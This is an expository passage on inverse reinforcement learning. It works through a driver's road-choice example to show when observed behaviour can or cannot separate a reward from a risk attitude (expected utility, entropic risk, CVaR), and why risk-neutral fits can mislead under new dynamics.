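# Separating reward from risk attitude in inverse reinforcement learning

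## What are reward and risk attitude, and what does inverse reinforcement learning observe?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone values from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward, a number for how good each action is in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, such as driving, nobody knows what reward to write down, but there are plenty of people who do the task well and can be observed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16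 to 24 per cent.

Most of these methods assume that people rank their options by the average outcome. Without that assumption, their risk attitude is unknown as well as their reward. Risk attitude is how their ranking depends on the distribution of outcomes beyond its average. Suppose a driver takes a long, safe road when a shorter one carries some chance of a crash. The driver's reward may make a crash so bad that even a small chance of one outweighs the time saved. Or the driver may think no worse of a crash than other people do, but have a risk attitude that favors accepting a worse average to avoid uncertainty. An observer would see the same choice in both cases.

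### The driver's problem as a Markov decision process

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and usually a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards along one course of events.

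The driver's choice can be modeled with three states: at the junction, crashed, and arrived. At the junction, taking the long road gives a reward of −4 and leads to "arrived" for certain. Taking the short road gives −2 and leads to "arrived" with probability 0.9 and to "crashed" with probability 0.1. The crashed state has a reward of −10 and then leads to "arrived", where nothing more happens. Ignoring discounting, the long road has a return of −4. The short road has a return of −2 nine times in ten and −12 one time in ten, which averages −3.

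A risk-neutral driver ranks policies by expected return alone and so takes the short road. If the driver takes the long road instead, either the crash penalty is at least 20 rather than 10, or the driver is not risk-neutral.

### What the observer has to work with

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Researchers call the person they observe the expert, whether or not that person is good at the task. The observer usually knows or can estimate the states, actions and dynamics, but never sees a reward.

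Theoretical work often assumes that the observer knows the expert's whole policy, but in practice the observer has a finite set of trajectories, which are records of the states the expert passed through and the actions they took. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how the policy can be estimated from trajectories. If the expert keeps returning to every state, the fraction of visits to state s in which they took action a converges to the true probability, and the same counting recovers the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks like 1/n in the number n of trajectories. Their error measure ignores directions that the behaviour cannot reveal.

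Shortage of data and ambiguity are separate problems. More trajectories solve the first, but they don't help when two different rewards produce the same policy. A reward is identifiable if the behaviour determines it, up to changes that don't affect preferences.

### Ways to write down a risk attitude

The oldest approach keeps the averaging but first passes the return through a utility function U, which is increasing. The expert then ranks policies by

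E[U(G)], where G is the return.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model experts this way. A linear U means the expert is risk neutral, a concave U means risk averse, and a convex U means risk seeking. With U(G) = −G², which is increasing and concave for returns at or below zero, the short road scores 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−144) = −18 and the long road scores −16, so the driver takes the long road. The driver would find a guaranteed return of about −4.24 as bad as the short road, although the short road's average return is −3.

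With a utility function of this kind, the right action may depend on how much reward the expert has already collected. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of choosing between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Most people would more readily gamble with €1,000 already in their wallet than with nothing in it. Lazzati and Metelli also asked 15 participants, all from their lab, what they would do in a five-step problem, and 10 gave answers that depended on the money collected so far. The group was small and unrepresentative, but for any expert who does choose this way, a record of which action is taken in each state leaves out part of the policy.

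Exponential utility avoids this. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, write it in the form known as the entropic risk measure:

V = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

A negative β means risk aversion, a positive β means risk seeking, and as β approaches zero, V approaches the plain average. Papers that work with costs often flip the sign. For the short road, β = −0.2 gives V ≈ −4.47, worse than the long road's −4, while β = 0.2 gives V ≈ −2.45. The driver switches roads at β ≈ −0.15. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, reward already collected factors out of the comparison and doesn't affect what to do next. An algorithm can therefore solve the problem one step at a time, backwards from the end.

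This convenience comes with extreme behaviour at large stakes. If every cost in the example is multiplied by ten, the driver with β = −0.2 treats the short road as equivalent to a certain cost of about 108.5, although its average cost is 30 and its highest possible cost is 120. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) describe this as a general drawback of expected utility. They cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that a little risk aversion over moderate costs implies an unrealistic amount over large ones.

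Their own proposal is to model the expert with a coherent risk measure. A risk measure ρ is any rule that turns a random cost Z into one number, and it counts as coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a adds exactly a, so ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z).
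- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two costs never adds risk.

The entropic measure fails the third axiom, as the example with tenfold costs shows: 108.5 is far more than ten times 4.47.

A representation theorem says what all coherent risk measures look like. Each one is the worst average cost over some set of probability distributions, the risk envelope:

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], over all q in the envelope.

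Suppose the driver's envelope contains every crash probability from 0.1 to 0.25. The worst of these is 0.25, so the short road scores 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5 and the driver takes the long one. (One can also read the envelope as a set of beliefs about how likely a crash is, which causes trouble for an observer later on.)

The standard example of a coherent risk measure is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For a continuous cost distribution,

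CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v], where Z exceeds v with probability α.

When there are only a few possible outcomes, the worst α fraction can include just part of an outcome's probability. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of the driver's trips on the short road consists of the 10 per cent that end in a crash and another 15 per cent that do not, so CVaR is (0.10 × 12 + 0.15 × 2) / 0.25 = 6. At α = 1 it is the average, 3, and at α = 0.1 it is the cost of a crash, 12. The driver is indifferent between the roads at α = 0.5 and prefers the long one at any smaller α.

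People also depart from expected utility in ways that have little to do with the shape of U, and Singh and colleagues list several theories that try to account for this. The best known is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and distort probabilities. A driver who treats a one-in-ten chance of a crash as one in five would score the short road at a cost of 4, the same as the long road, without any curvature in U.

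### What stays ambiguous when the expert is risk-neutral

Behaviour does not determine a unique reward, even if the observer knows that the expert is risk-neutral. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Even without such degenerate cases, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which policy is best.

Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only kinds of change guaranteed to preserve the optimal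 policies. A potential that is the same in every state adds the same constant to every reward.

The driver example shows why this works. Suppose the crashed state has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0, again without discounting. Moving into the crashed state adds 5 to the reward, and moving out of it subtracts 5. These changes cancel, so every sequence of events has the same return as before.

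When the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it does in much of the literature, the extra 5 for moving into the crash has to enter as an average over the dynamics. The short road then earns −2 + 0.1 × 5 = −1.5, the crashed state earns −15, and the average return is still −3. But the −1.5 assumes a crash probability of 0.1. If the road gets worse and the probability rises to 0.18, the short road returns −3.8 on average under the original reward, which is still better than the long road, but −4.2 under the reshaped reward, which is worse. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that explain behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

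The averaged version also widens the spread of the short road's return, from −2 or −12 to −1.5 or −16.5. The mean is the same, so the change matters to a risk-averse driver but not to a risk-neutral one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Either reward is enough to copy the driver at this junction, with these dynamics, but predicting the driver's choice on a different road requires knowing which one is right.

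### How a second environment can remove the ambiguity

Cao and colleagues show that the right second observation is enough when the risk-neutral expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that it maximises expected reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for randomness in its choices. It takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of what follows.

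This makes behaviour more informative. With λ = 1, our driver would take the short road about 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows λ, as Cao and colleagues assume, can work out from that frequency that the short road is better than the long one by exactly 1, and so learns the scale of the reward. A deterministic driver's choices would show only that the short road was better.

What remains in doubt is how to split Q into its parts. Their first theorem says that for any function v over the states, exactly one reward both produces the observed policy π and has v as its value function, the value of being in each state:

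r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here T is the dynamics, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The observer can pick v freely, so with n states there are n free numbers. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n undetermined.

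An observer might instead watch two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each expert gives an equation like the one above, with its own v. The left-hand sides are equal, so equating the right-hand sides gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if they differ enough that the equations leave only a constant undetermined. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour, so an observer cannot recover the constant from behaviour alone.

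They stated this condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test of a matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows. Identification succeeds if and only if the matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors has rank 2n − 1.

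The driver's problem fails this test. With three states, the rank would have to be 5, but it cannot exceed 4 however much the crash probability differs between the two roads, because the driver has a real choice only at the junction. Changing only the discount factor does not help here either. Rolland and colleagues show that this works only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects across the states. They also prove that no number of experts is enough when part of the state evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices often do, so this result applies to many realistic problems.

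Passing the test is not quite enough in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. Economists often assume instead that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust point out that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward.

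The theorem also assumes a particular attitude to risk. The entropy bonus makes the expert's choices noisy, but the expert still ranks policies by an average. Two environments resolve the ambiguity in the reward under that assumption, but the theorem guarantees nothing if the assumption is false.

### Three learning problems

Lazzati and Metelli separate the tasks that arise once the expert may have a utility function as well as a reward:

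1. Given the reward, infer the utility.
2. Given the utility, infer the reward. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the case where the utility is linear.
3. Infer both.

Separating the two is useful because the reward then describes the task and the utility describes the person. An observer who fits only a reward will attribute any risk aversion to it, for instance by overestimating how much a driver dislikes crashes. But separating them requires outcomes that depend on chance. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when the dynamics are deterministic, the utility has no effect on which policies are optimal, because every increasing function ranks guaranteed returns in the same order. For example, an observer can't learn a driver's risk attitude if the driver only chooses between roads of known length.

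Some methods describe the risk attitude with something other than a utility function. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Liu and Liu (2026) infer which of a broad class of risk objectives an agent is pursuing, and allow for agents who sometimes act at random or make mistakes. The same three problems arise however the risk attitude is described.

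Suppose the driver scores roads by CVaR and the observer sees the driver take the long road. Let c be the cost of a crash, on top of the 2 for the trip. For any α of at least 0.1, the short road scores 2 + 0.1c/α. This must be at least 4, the long road's score, so c ≥ 20α. If the observer knows that c = 10, then α is at most 0.5. If the observer knows that the driver is risk-neutral, so that α = 1, then c is at least 20. If the observer knows neither c nor α, they can infer only the inequality.

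## When do a different reward and a different risk attitude explain the same behaviour?

The driver who takes the long road may assign a large penalty to crashes or may dislike uncertainty, and the inequality c ≥ 20α is consistent with both. How much ambiguity remains depends on the environment. If the expert maximises E[U(G)], where U is strictly increasing, we can settle most cases by comparing how two rewards, with returns G and G′, order the possible trajectories. If the orders agree, then G′ = φ(G) for some strictly increasing function φ. An expert with return G′ and utility U′(x) = U(φ⁻¹(x)) then assigns every trajectory the same utility as an expert with G and U, so the two make the same choices between gambles. If the orders disagree, no strictly increasing U′ can make the utilities match, because it preserves the order given by G′. The difference will show up in behaviour if the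 environment offers a choice between trajectories that G and G′ order differently.

### When only the final outcome counts

The two explanations are hardest to tell apart when the expert makes one choice and receives one reward. The expert then ranks gambles by

Σ p(x) U(r(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. The reward and the utility function enter only through the composite U(r), so an observer can stretch r in any increasing way and undo the change in U.

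Suppose there are three prizes, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 25 and 100, and U is the square root. The utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and the expert is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. Many other pairs give the same utilities:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Utilities of A, B, C | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 100 | 0, 5, 10 | averse |
| 0, 50, 100 | 0, 5, 10 | neutral |
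| 0, 80, 100 | 0, 5, 10 | seeking |

These three experts agree about every gamble over the prizes. Observing more choices would give more precise estimates of the utilities, but would not separate r from U. Noisy choices don't help either. If the expert picks each option with probability proportional to exp(expected utility/λ), the choice frequencies determine only differences in U(r), in units of λ, and not r itself.

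A longer task has the same problem if all the reward comes at the end. In chess, if only the result matters, the return is the reward for a win, a draw or a loss, however many moves the game takes. A player who plays for draws may value a draw almost as much as a win, or may dislike gambling on the result.

Decision theorists described this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The lottery averages four oranges, so this person is risk-averse by the standard definition in economics. But if the first three oranges are worth as much to them as the next five, then eight oranges are worth twice as much as three, and a risk-neutral person would also be indifferent between the two options.

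They write the utility of an outcome as u(x) = u_v(v(x)), where v measures strength of preference, meaning how much better one outcome is than another, and u_v captures the remaining attitude to risk. In the terms used here, v is the reward and u_v is U. With the curvature of a function f defined as −f″/f′, the curvature of u is the curvature of v plus v′ times the curvature of u_v. Choices between one-step gambles reveal only this sum. For instance, a person who ranks gambles by average money has a linear u, but v could be √x and u_v could be v². Each extra dollar would then be worth less to this person than the last, but a taste for risk would offset this.

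Dyer and Sarin also suggest that people's well-known tendency to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses may come from v instead of from risk attitude. An S-shaped v with a constant relative risk attitude could produce that pattern. They offer this as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers disagree about whether v and u_v are separate. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes. If people's preferences worked this way, U would be linear, and one-step gambles would measure the reward directly. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn, among others, rejected the idea because the axioms for strength of preference don't involve risk. One-step choices fit both views equally well, so settling the question for any particular person takes choices over several steps, with rewards that add across steps.

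### When nothing is left to chance

Lazzati and Metelli proved that U has no effect on which policies are optimal when the dynamics are deterministic. An expert can still create risk by randomising. For example, a driver could toss a coin between a 10-minute road and a 30-minute road, and U affects whether the driver prefers that to a certain 20 minutes. But the coin toss is never better than taking the 10-minute road.

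The result requires U to be strictly increasing. If U is flat between two returns, the expert doesn't care which one they get and may take the lower.

Other descriptions of risk attitude give the same result, because they value a guaranteed amount at exactly that amount. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) lists this as a basic property of the entropic risk measure, and for coherent risk measures it follows from the axioms.

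U has no effect in deterministic environments, so it can't distort what an observer learns about r there. This makes choices with certain outcomes a good way to measure reward.

### When there are only two possible outcomes

Even when outcomes are random, behaviour does not reveal risk attitude if every course of action leads to one of the same two returns. Suppose two roads take equally long and differ only in the probability p of a crash. Expected utility is p U(crash) + (1 − p) U(arrival), which falls as p rises for any increasing U. Every driver therefore takes the safer road, however averse to risk they are and however bad they think a crash would be.

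In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) consider experts with an unknown cost function and an unknown risk measure built from CVaRs. They observe that if the cost takes only two values, the expert minimises the chance of the higher one, whatever the values and the risk measure, so different costs and risk attitudes can explain the same choices. Ties are a small exception. With CVaR at α = 0.25, roads with crash probabilities of 30 and 40 per cent are equally bad, because the worst quarter of cases consists entirely of crashes on either road. An expert who sometimes picks the 40 per cent road would therefore reveal something about their risk measure.

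With a third value, the expert has to weigh a moderate loss against a severe one. Suppose one action costs 0.4 with probability p, another costs 1 with probability q, and both otherwise cost nothing. A CVaR expert with α = 0.25 is indifferent when q = 0.4p, as long as p is at most 0.25. Raising p further doesn't make the first action any worse for this expert, who is indifferent at q = 0.1 whether p is 0.3 or 0.9. An observer who could vary p and q could plot the q at which the expert is indifferent against p, then read the cost ratio from the initial slope and α from the value of p where the line becomes flat.

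For an expert with a utility function, the indifference line is straight throughout, and its slope gives only the ratio of the two disutilities. These are values of the composite of U and the reward, so the slope can't separate the two. In a one-step problem, then, three outcomes can be enough to separate cost from CVaR level, but no number of outcomes separates reward from an unrestricted U, because a new utility function can always offset a stretched reward and a new α generally can't.

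The number of possible returns matters, rather than the number of possible rewards. Three steps with a reward of 0 or 1 at each can give four different returns.

### When the unit of reward is unknown

Many methods assume a particular form for the risk attitude, which rules out most of these alternative explanations. Exponential utility leaves one that is easy to overlook. Multiply every reward by k > 0 and divide β by k. The entropic value becomes

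(k/β) log E[exp((β/k) · kG)] = k · (1/β) log E[exp(βG)],

which is k times what it was before, so every ranking of policies stays the same. Behaviour can reveal the product of the reward's scale and the risk coefficient, but neither one separately. The driver from the previous section switches to the long road at β ≈ −0.15. If the same rewards were written in units ten times smaller, so that a crash cost 100, the switch would come at β ≈ −0.015.

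For small β, *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, approximates the entropic value. Written in this report's sign convention, the approximation is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. Multiplying the rewards by k multiplies the mean by k but the variance by k², so dividing β by k keeps the relative weight of the two terms the same.

Raskin and Cochran, writing for agricultural economists, explain this in terms of units. A coefficient of absolute risk aversion is measured in the reciprocal of the unit used for outcomes. A coefficient of 0.0001 per dollar means that marginal utility falls by 0.01 per cent with each extra dollar. If the same person's income is recorded in thousands of dollars, the coefficient is 0.1. In inverse reinforcement learning the unit of reward is unknown, so we can't tell from two experts' learned values of β which of them is more risk-averse unless some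 other assumption puts their rewards on the same scale.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that sensitivity to units is a problem in finance, where people convert between currencies, and that reinforcement learning partly avoids it by normalising rewards. Normalising is convenient for planning, but for an observer it only fixes the unit by convention, so the fitted β depends on the range of rewards in the task.

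Even the product is usually known only roughly. Marthe and colleagues prove that, as β varies in a finite problem, the optimal policy changes at only finitely many breakpoints and stays the same between them. They also show that in a randomly generated problem, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in a single state at a single time step. One demonstrated policy therefore gives only a range for β, even if the observer knows the reward exactly. The driver's choice of the long road, for example, shows only that β is below about −0.15.

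CVaR, by contrast, is positively homogeneous, so changing the unit of cost leaves every ranking the same without any adjustment to α. The driver is indifferent between the roads at α = 0.5 whether costs are in minutes or hours. The scale of the reward is still unknown, but this is harmless. Cheng and colleagues use positive homogeneity and translation invariance to rescale all their candidate cost functions to run from 0 to 1.

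Power utilities such as the square root are also insensitive to scale, since √(kG) = √k × √G, but they are sensitive to added constants. Adding 1,000 to every return makes the square-root expert nearly risk-neutral over the three prizes, but makes no difference to an expert with exponential utility or CVaR. An observer who assumes a square-root utility must therefore know what return counts as zero.

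### What adding rewards over time reveals

Now let the expert receive one of the three prizes at each of three steps, without discounting. The sequence C, A, A has a return of 100, and B, B, B has a return of 75. Both returns are certain, so U does not affect the choice, and the expert prefers C, A, A.

An observer who assumed risk neutrality would wrongly predict that the expert prefers B, B, B to C, A, A. From the expert's indifference between B and an even chance of A or C, the observer would infer rewards of 0, 50 and 100 for A, B and C, so B, B, B would return 150 and C, A, A only 100. These inferred rewards are the expert's utilities, U(r), multiplied by ten. They predict choices between one-step gambles perfectly. Over several steps, however, the observer adds up the utilities of the separate rewards, which for B, B, B gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 before scaling, while the expert takes the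 utility of the total reward, √(25 + 25 + 25) ≈ 8.7.

An observer who sees both choices can reject risk neutrality. Suppose A has a reward of 0 and C has 100. If the expert were risk-neutral, B's reward would have to be 50 to explain the choice involving the gamble, but less than 33.3 to explain the sure choice. An expert who values B at less than 33.3 and still accepts it in place of a gamble averaging 50 must be risk-averse.

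A fourth step gives the exact reward. The expert is indifferent between C, A, A, A and B, B, B, B, so B must be worth a quarter as much as C. This step uses additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when someone's ordering of combinations is enough to put numbers on the parts. The economist Gérard Debreu published the theory in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed it independently in 1964.

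The method works like marking out a ruler. Take two steps and a large supply of prizes, and choose a poor prize a and a better prize b for the second step. Start with any prize x₀ in the first step, and look for a prize x₁ such that the expert is indifferent between x₁ followed by a and x₀ followed by b. Because rewards add,

r(x₁) − r(x₀) = r(b) − r(a).

The next step is to find a prize x₂ such that x₂ followed by a is as good as x₁ followed by b. Repeating this step gives prizes x₀, x₁, x₂, … that are equally spaced in reward. None of these comparisons involves chance, so the spacing does not depend on the expert's U.

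Returns have no natural unit or zero. The reward can therefore be rescaled, and if all trajectories have the same number of steps, it can also be shifted, because adding a constant to every reward available at one step raises every return equally. The constant can differ between steps, but the scale must be the same for all of them.

Once the observer knows the returns, they can find U from the expert's choices between gambles. The observer sets the utility of the worst return to 0 and that of the best to 1. For any return g in between, they find the probability p at which the expert is indifferent between g for certain and a gamble that gives the best return with probability p and the worst otherwise. Then U(g) = p. If we take returns from 0 to 100 in the example, the expert is indifferent between a certain 25 and a 50 per cent chance of 100, and between a certain 75 and a chance of about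 87 per cent of 100. A different unit or zero for the return would change the formula for U but none of the expert's choices.

This is close to the third of three methods that Dyer and Sarin discuss for measuring strength of preference. The first is to infer it from lotteries, which assumes that the person has no separate attitude to risk. The second is introspection, which cannot be checked against observed choices. The third is to ask how much money a person would pay to exchange one outcome for another, which works if the values of the money and the outcome add without interacting. In a sequence of rewards, the rewards at other steps take the place of money. Defining the return in a Markov decision process as a sum assumes this additivity.

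Their test for risk aversion also applies here. A person is relatively risk-averse if they value a 50-50 gamble between two outcomes below the point halfway between those outcomes in strength of preference. The halfway point between A and C is a reward of 50, and the expert values the gamble at 25, so the expert is relatively risk-averse.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a version of this for infinite sequences with discounting. If two rewards, each a function of state and action, rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions the same way by return, with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5, then their returns satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for constants a and b, with b > 0. The φ in the test at the start of this section must therefore be a straight line. An observer who knows how the expert ranks all these sequences thus knows the return up to scale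 and an added constant.

The proof uses the share of the total discounted weight that each state-action pair receives. The return is a linear function of these shares. If γ is at least 0.5, a sequence that switches between any two pairs can split the weight between them in any proportion. With γ = 0.5, for example, the steps carry a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the weight. The sequence A, C, A, A, ... gives C a quarter of the weight, and its return of 50 equals the return from getting B forever. If an expert is indifferent between the two, B's reward must be a quarter of the way from A's to C's. Enough ties like this one determine all the rewards relative to each other.

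### When the choices are not rich enough

As well as several steps, these results require the expert to face enough trade-offs and the observer to see the outcomes of the expert's choices when facing them.

Heavy discounting can remove the trade-offs. Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether their condition on γ is strictly necessary, but the example with three prizes shows that some lower limit is needed. If γ is 0.1, everything after a given step is worth at most 100 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 11.1, as seen from that step. The smallest difference between two prizes is 25, so the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which is better. The same is true if B is worth 50, so rewards of 0, 25, 100 and of 0, 50, 100 put all sequences in the same order. Someone who fits the wrong reward can therefore choose a U that makes up for it in every gamble, even over infinitely many steps.

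A short horizon can also leave the reward only partly determined. In the undiscounted three-step problem, the ten possible returns have the same order for any reward for B between 0 and 33.3. If U may be any increasing function, preferences between gambles over these returns cannot narrow that range. Assuming that U is concave narrows it a great deal, since an observer who knew all the expert's preferences between such gambles could place the reward for B between about 24.2 and 26.0. The assumption may narrow the range less in other cases, and it would be wrong if the expert's attitude varied between risk aversion and risk seeking.

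Additivity also doesn't help separate reward from risk attitude if the same rewards never recur in different combinations. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, in which each history leads to its own final state. An observer can then turn the return into any function of itself by choosing a suitable reward for each final state. The example with three prizes avoids this problem because it assumes that B has the same reward at every step and after every history. This assumption could be false of the expert. Someone who has had B twice may be tired of it, and so prefer C, A, A to B, B, B for reasons unrelated to risk.

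The environment's dynamics also limit what the observer can learn. Skalse and colleagues note that rewards for impossible transitions can change arbitrarily without affecting the average reward for any action. If no road leads from one town to another, the observer cannot learn from the expert's behaviour how much they would value the trip. Few real environments let the expert choose between guaranteed trajectories, so the observer may never see the comparisons that do not depend on U.

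Potential shaping can also produce a different reward that explains the same behaviour. If the reward can depend on the next state and the potential is the same in every starting state, shaping shifts all returns by the same amount, and a matching shift in U cancels it. If the potential differs between starting states, their returns shift by different amounts. This doesn't affect a risk-neutral expert's behaviour, but for most utility functions it changes how willing the expert is to gamble from each starting state.

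Demonstrations contain less information than the theorem assumes. An optimal expert shows which course of action is best in each situation, but not how the others compare. Skalse and colleagues treat direct comparisons between trajectories as a separate source of data, and a complete set of them would supply the ordering that Skalse and Abate start from. An observer who has only demonstrations needs to see the expert choose from many different sets of options, which is easiest if the observer can design the environments. The exact ties used in the ruler method are also rare in practice. Inequalities are more common, but they narrow the set of possible rewards only gradually.

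Finally, the argument depends on knowing the general form of the expert's decision rule. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on learning the reward and the decision rule together from a single stream of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner who prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the behaviour without capturing what the expert wants. The three-prize observer avoids this by assuming that the expert maximises E[U(G)], which leaves only r and U unknown.

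### Preferences that no risk-neutral reward can reproduce

The additivity that makes identification possible also limits the behaviour that a risk-neutral reward can explain. In the example, one of the expert's choices requires B to be worth 50, and the other requires it to be worth less than 33.3. An observer who assumes risk neutrality therefore cannot find any reward for A, B and C, added up over steps and averaged over gambles, that matches both choices.

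Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can express exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility over the return from an agent's original reward, unless that reward is trivial. To make an ordinary reinforcement learning agent cautious in this way, the original reward R₁ would have to be replaced with a reward R₂ whose return is a concave function of the old one, G₂ = f(G₁). Because an increasing f leaves the order of trajectories unchanged, their theorem applies, and f must be a straight line if γ ≥ 0.5 and all sequences count.

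The paper's intuitive explanation is that a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, while a risk-averse expert's choice may depend on how much reward they have already earned. This explanation doesn't cover exponential utility, where past reward doesn't affect what the expert should do next but the theorem still applies.

One can get around the theorem by changing the states. In the three-step problem, one could define a separate state for each of the 27 possible histories and give a single reward at the end, equal to the square root of the total. A risk-neutral agent with this reward would have exactly the expert's preferences. However, constructing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different environment, as Skalse and Abate argue for tree-shaped environments.

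The theorem also covers preferences between all trajectories, and matching only the best policy is much easier. Skalse and Abate show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. They consider this too weak a standard, because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment and so need a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, likewise notes that many existing reward learning methods assume a Markovian reward, and calls for methods that work with other kinds of objective.

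In inverse reinforcement learning, a good fit is weak evidence about an agent's risk attitude because policies are easy to match. If a risk-averse driver's choices depend only on the current state, some risk-neutral reward will reproduce all of them. An observer could watch the driver take the long road a thousand times, fit a risk-neutral reward that predicts every choice, and still have no reason to think the driver is risk-neutral.

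## What goes wrong when a reward learned as if the expert were risk-neutral is used under new dynamics?

A risk-neutral reward that fits a risk-averse driver is enough to copy the driver on familiar roads, but people usually learn a reward to use it on other roads or in other weather. Under these new dynamics, its predictions of the driver's choices may be exactly right or badly wrong, depending on what kind of risk attitude the observer overlooked and whether rewards accumulate.

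### When the mistake is harmless

Suppose the expert maximises expected utility and receives all the reward at the end, without discounting. The expert's behaviour then depends on the reward and the utility function only through U(r), as in the previous section, so an observer who assumes risk neutrality will fit U(r) and mistake it for r. New dynamics change the probabilities of the outcomes but not U(r), so the observer's predictions stay correct.

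This works only if the observer fits a separate value for every outcome, including the certain ones. Suppose a driver has the utility function U(G) = −G², an accident costs 10, and the driver can pay a toll to avoid the risk. At an accident probability of 0.05, taking the risk has an expected utility of −0.05 × 100 = −5, so the driver will pay up to √5 ≈ 2.24. An observer who takes tolls at face value infers an accident cost of about 45 and predicts that the driver would pay up to 22 at a probability of 0.5, when the driver would actually pay only about 7. An observer who lets the value of each toll vary can find that an accident is worth −100 and a toll of t is worth −t², which gives the right answer at both probabilities.

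### When costs add up over several steps

Fitting a value for each outcome is no longer enough once rewards accumulate. For the three-prize expert, values fitted to one-step gambles gave the wrong prediction for B, B, B. New dynamics can cause this kind of error even if every event remains as likely as before.

Suppose the same driver makes two trips, each with a 0.05 chance of an accident, and can pay a single toll of 4 beforehand to remove the risk on both. The reward fitted to single trips is −100 for an accident and −16 for the toll. Expected return is a sum over steps, so it is 2 × 0.05 × (−100) = −10 for the two risky trips. This is higher than −16, so an agent with this reward does not pay the toll.

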